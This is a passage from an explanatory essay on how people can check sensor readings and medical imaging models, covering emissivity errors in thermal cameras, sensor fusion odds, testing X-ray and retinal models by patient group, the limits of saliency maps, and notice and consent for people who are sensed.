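where T is the true temperature and Tₛ that of the surroundings, both in kelvin. A polished copper bar at 90 °C with an ε of 0.1, in a room at 20 °C, would appear to be at about 29 °C. The electrician would see a cool colour on a part hot enough to burn them. A piece of black tape with an ε of 0.95 on the same bar would appear to be at 87 °C.

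The display therefore lets people check whether something looks warmer than its surroundings, but to judge how hot it is, they need to know the material and the scale. They also can't use the display to detect a sensor fault, because it is made from the same readings the program used.

### Checking with a second instrument

A second, independent sensor can reveal such faults. Suppose it detects a real object with probability h and gives a false alarm with probability f. If it also detects something, this multiplies the odds that the first sensor was right by h/f, and if it doesn't, by (1 − h)/(1 − f).

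Suppose a rescue robot's radar reports a person behind thick smoke, and such reports are right half the time. A thermal camera detects 90% of people and gives a false alarm in 10% of cases where no one is there. If the camera also detects someone, the chance that a person is there rises from 50% to 90%. If it doesn't, the chance falls to 10%.

An ordinary camera might detect only 20% of people through the smoke, with the same rate of false alarms. If it shows nobody, the chance that someone is there falls only from 50% to 47%. A supervisor who trusted the ordinary picture because it was familiar might call off the search on almost no evidence. These figures also assume that the sensors make independent errors, as the simple formula for sensor fusion does.

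Doctors can often check an X-ray model in a similar way. Pal, Chellappa and Umair (2025), in *Encoding of Demographic and Anatomical Information*, note that models can use chest X-rays to estimate heart measurements that doctors normally take with ultrasound. A hospital could give an ultrasound to the patients a model flags, and also to a random sample of the others to find cases the model misses.

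This checks the model's conclusion but not how the model reached it. A model that inferred heart disease partly from a patient's age or race could pass the check at one hospital and fail it at another with different patients.

### Comparing judgements with later facts

People can also wait and see whether a model was right. Besides predicting sex and age, Poplin and colleagues used retinal photographs to predict who would have a heart attack or another major cardiovascular event within five years. Their model's AUC was 0.70, compared with 0.72 for a standard risk calculator. Nobody had to understand the pattern to make this comparison, but it took five years of records, and the test group had only 150 events.

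Testers need to check each group of patients separately, because good overall accuracy can hide a high miss rate in one group. This takes a lot of data. Sutariya and Petersen's test set included 35 examples of each disease for each racial group. If a model missed 20% of one group's cases, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points with 35 patients and 2.5 points with 1,000.

The later facts can also be wrong. If the record of who was ill comes from doctors who overlook disease in some patients, a model that repeats their mistakes will look accurate. If the model wrongly calls a patient healthy, that patient may never have another test, so the mistake may never enter the records. A reviewer's mistake in overruling a correct warning may also go unrecorded for this reason. A hospital can reduce both problems by following up a random sample of these patients.

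If testers suspect that a model is using a particular clue, they can remove the clue and test the model again. Sutariya and Petersen cropped chest X-rays to the area around the lungs. On images from another hospital, the AUC for race fell from 0.623 to 0.593, while the AUC for disease barely changed, from 0.742 to 0.738. Blacking out everything outside the lungs reduced the AUC for race further, to 0.566, but made the model worse at finding disease. They call cropping an effective way to reduce the risk of racial shortcuts, but the effect is small, and cropping didn't reduce the AUC for race on images from the original hospital.

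Developers can also reduce a performance gap between groups without knowing what causes it. Gichoya and colleagues recommend designing models to produce equal results for different racial groups, since race is so hard to remove from the images. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* reports that one such training method for tissue images reduced gaps by up to 88.5%.

### Do explanations help people check?

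A common way to explain a model's judgement is a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most affected the result. In the maps that Poplin and colleagues showed to ophthalmologists, the networks seemed to rely on the optic disc to predict sex. But the maps came from smaller, less accurate networks that the researchers trained separately, so they may not explain the predictions of the networks that achieved an AUC of 0.97.

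Even an accurate map shows only which parts of an image a model used. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues trained networks to predict sex from retinal images of people with diabetic eye disease. The maps highlighted the centre of the retina in women, and the optic disc and outer blood vessels in men. The researchers acknowledge that the maps don't show which features the networks used in those areas. When Gichoya and colleagues studied models that predict race from X-rays, they found no region that consistently mattered.

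Another method changes an image to show what would make the model more confident. The 2023 study of generative AI used it on a model that predicted race from X-rays, and found that a lower collarbone relative to the top of the lungs made the model more likely to predict that a patient was Black. That finding is far more specific than a highlighted region. But a panel of experts who examined the results couldn't determine whether features such as bone density reflected biology, living conditions or the way staff took the images. An explanation can therefore identify a clue without showing whether doctors should rely on it.

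There is little evidence on whether such explanations improve people's decisions, but one experiment is encouraging. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues used a network trained on retinal photographs to suggest how men's and women's eyes differ, then confirmed several of the differences on new images. According to *Leveraging AI to accelerate scientific discoveries*, a summary of the study, men's retinas had longer blood vessels with more branches, and a darker area around the optic disc.

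The researchers then taught these features to 26 ophthalmologists. Before the training, the ophthalmologists had done no better than chance or than 31 people with no expertise. After the training, their scores rose by 2.63 standard deviations, a very large improvement. So when nobody can see a pattern, the reason may be that nobody has learned to look for it.

However, the ophthalmologists learned to do the network's task, which is different from catching its mistakes. If the network also relied on something they hadn't learned, they might overrule it when it was right. The method also works only for features that people can see once someone points them out. A doctor could learn to notice a darker area around the optic disc, but probably not a faint texture spread across a whole X-ray.

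### People who don't know they are being sensed

The people a system observes are often best placed to correct it. Someone who hears that a sensor placed them in a storeroom at nine o'clock can explain that they were at home. They can do this only if they know that the sensor exists and what it reported.

A visible video camera gives people some notice, so they can avoid it or cover their faces. Nobody can see or hear Wi-Fi sensing, and leaving a phone at home doesn't prevent it. A sign at the entrance could explain what the system detects, whether it identifies people, how long the owner keeps the data, and whom to contact about a mistake. A sign that said only "Wi-Fi in use" wouldn't be enough, because most people would think it meant internet access.

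Getting people's consent is harder than notifying them. Customers who object can go to another café, but employees can't easily work elsewhere, and a passer-by may be in range before reaching the sign. Where people can't easily avoid the sensors, it would make more sense to restrict what the owner may do with the signals, for example by allowing a system to count people but not identify them.

Patients usually know that someone is taking a picture, but may not know what a model can infer from it. A person who agrees to an eye test probably doesn't expect a model to use the photograph to estimate whether they smoke. Their consent could specify the purpose, so a hospital would have to ask again before using the image to predict something unrelated to their care.

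Removing names from images doesn't solve this problem. Poplin and colleagues used some photographs from consenting volunteers in UK Biobank, a British research project, but most came from routine eye screening by EyePACS, an American company that serves clinics worldwide. EyePACS removed identifying details, and an ethics board exempted the work from full review. The photographs still contained enough information to predict each patient's sex and, to some extent, their ethnicity.

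Keeping patients' race private can conflict with checking for bias. Gichoya and colleagues recommend that medical datasets include patients' self-reported race where possible, because testers can't compare results between groups without it. Hospitals could ask patients for this information separately, explain that it is for testing, and keep it out of the model's input. Patients who refused would be missing from the tests, so if refusals were more common in one group, the results for that group would be less reliable.
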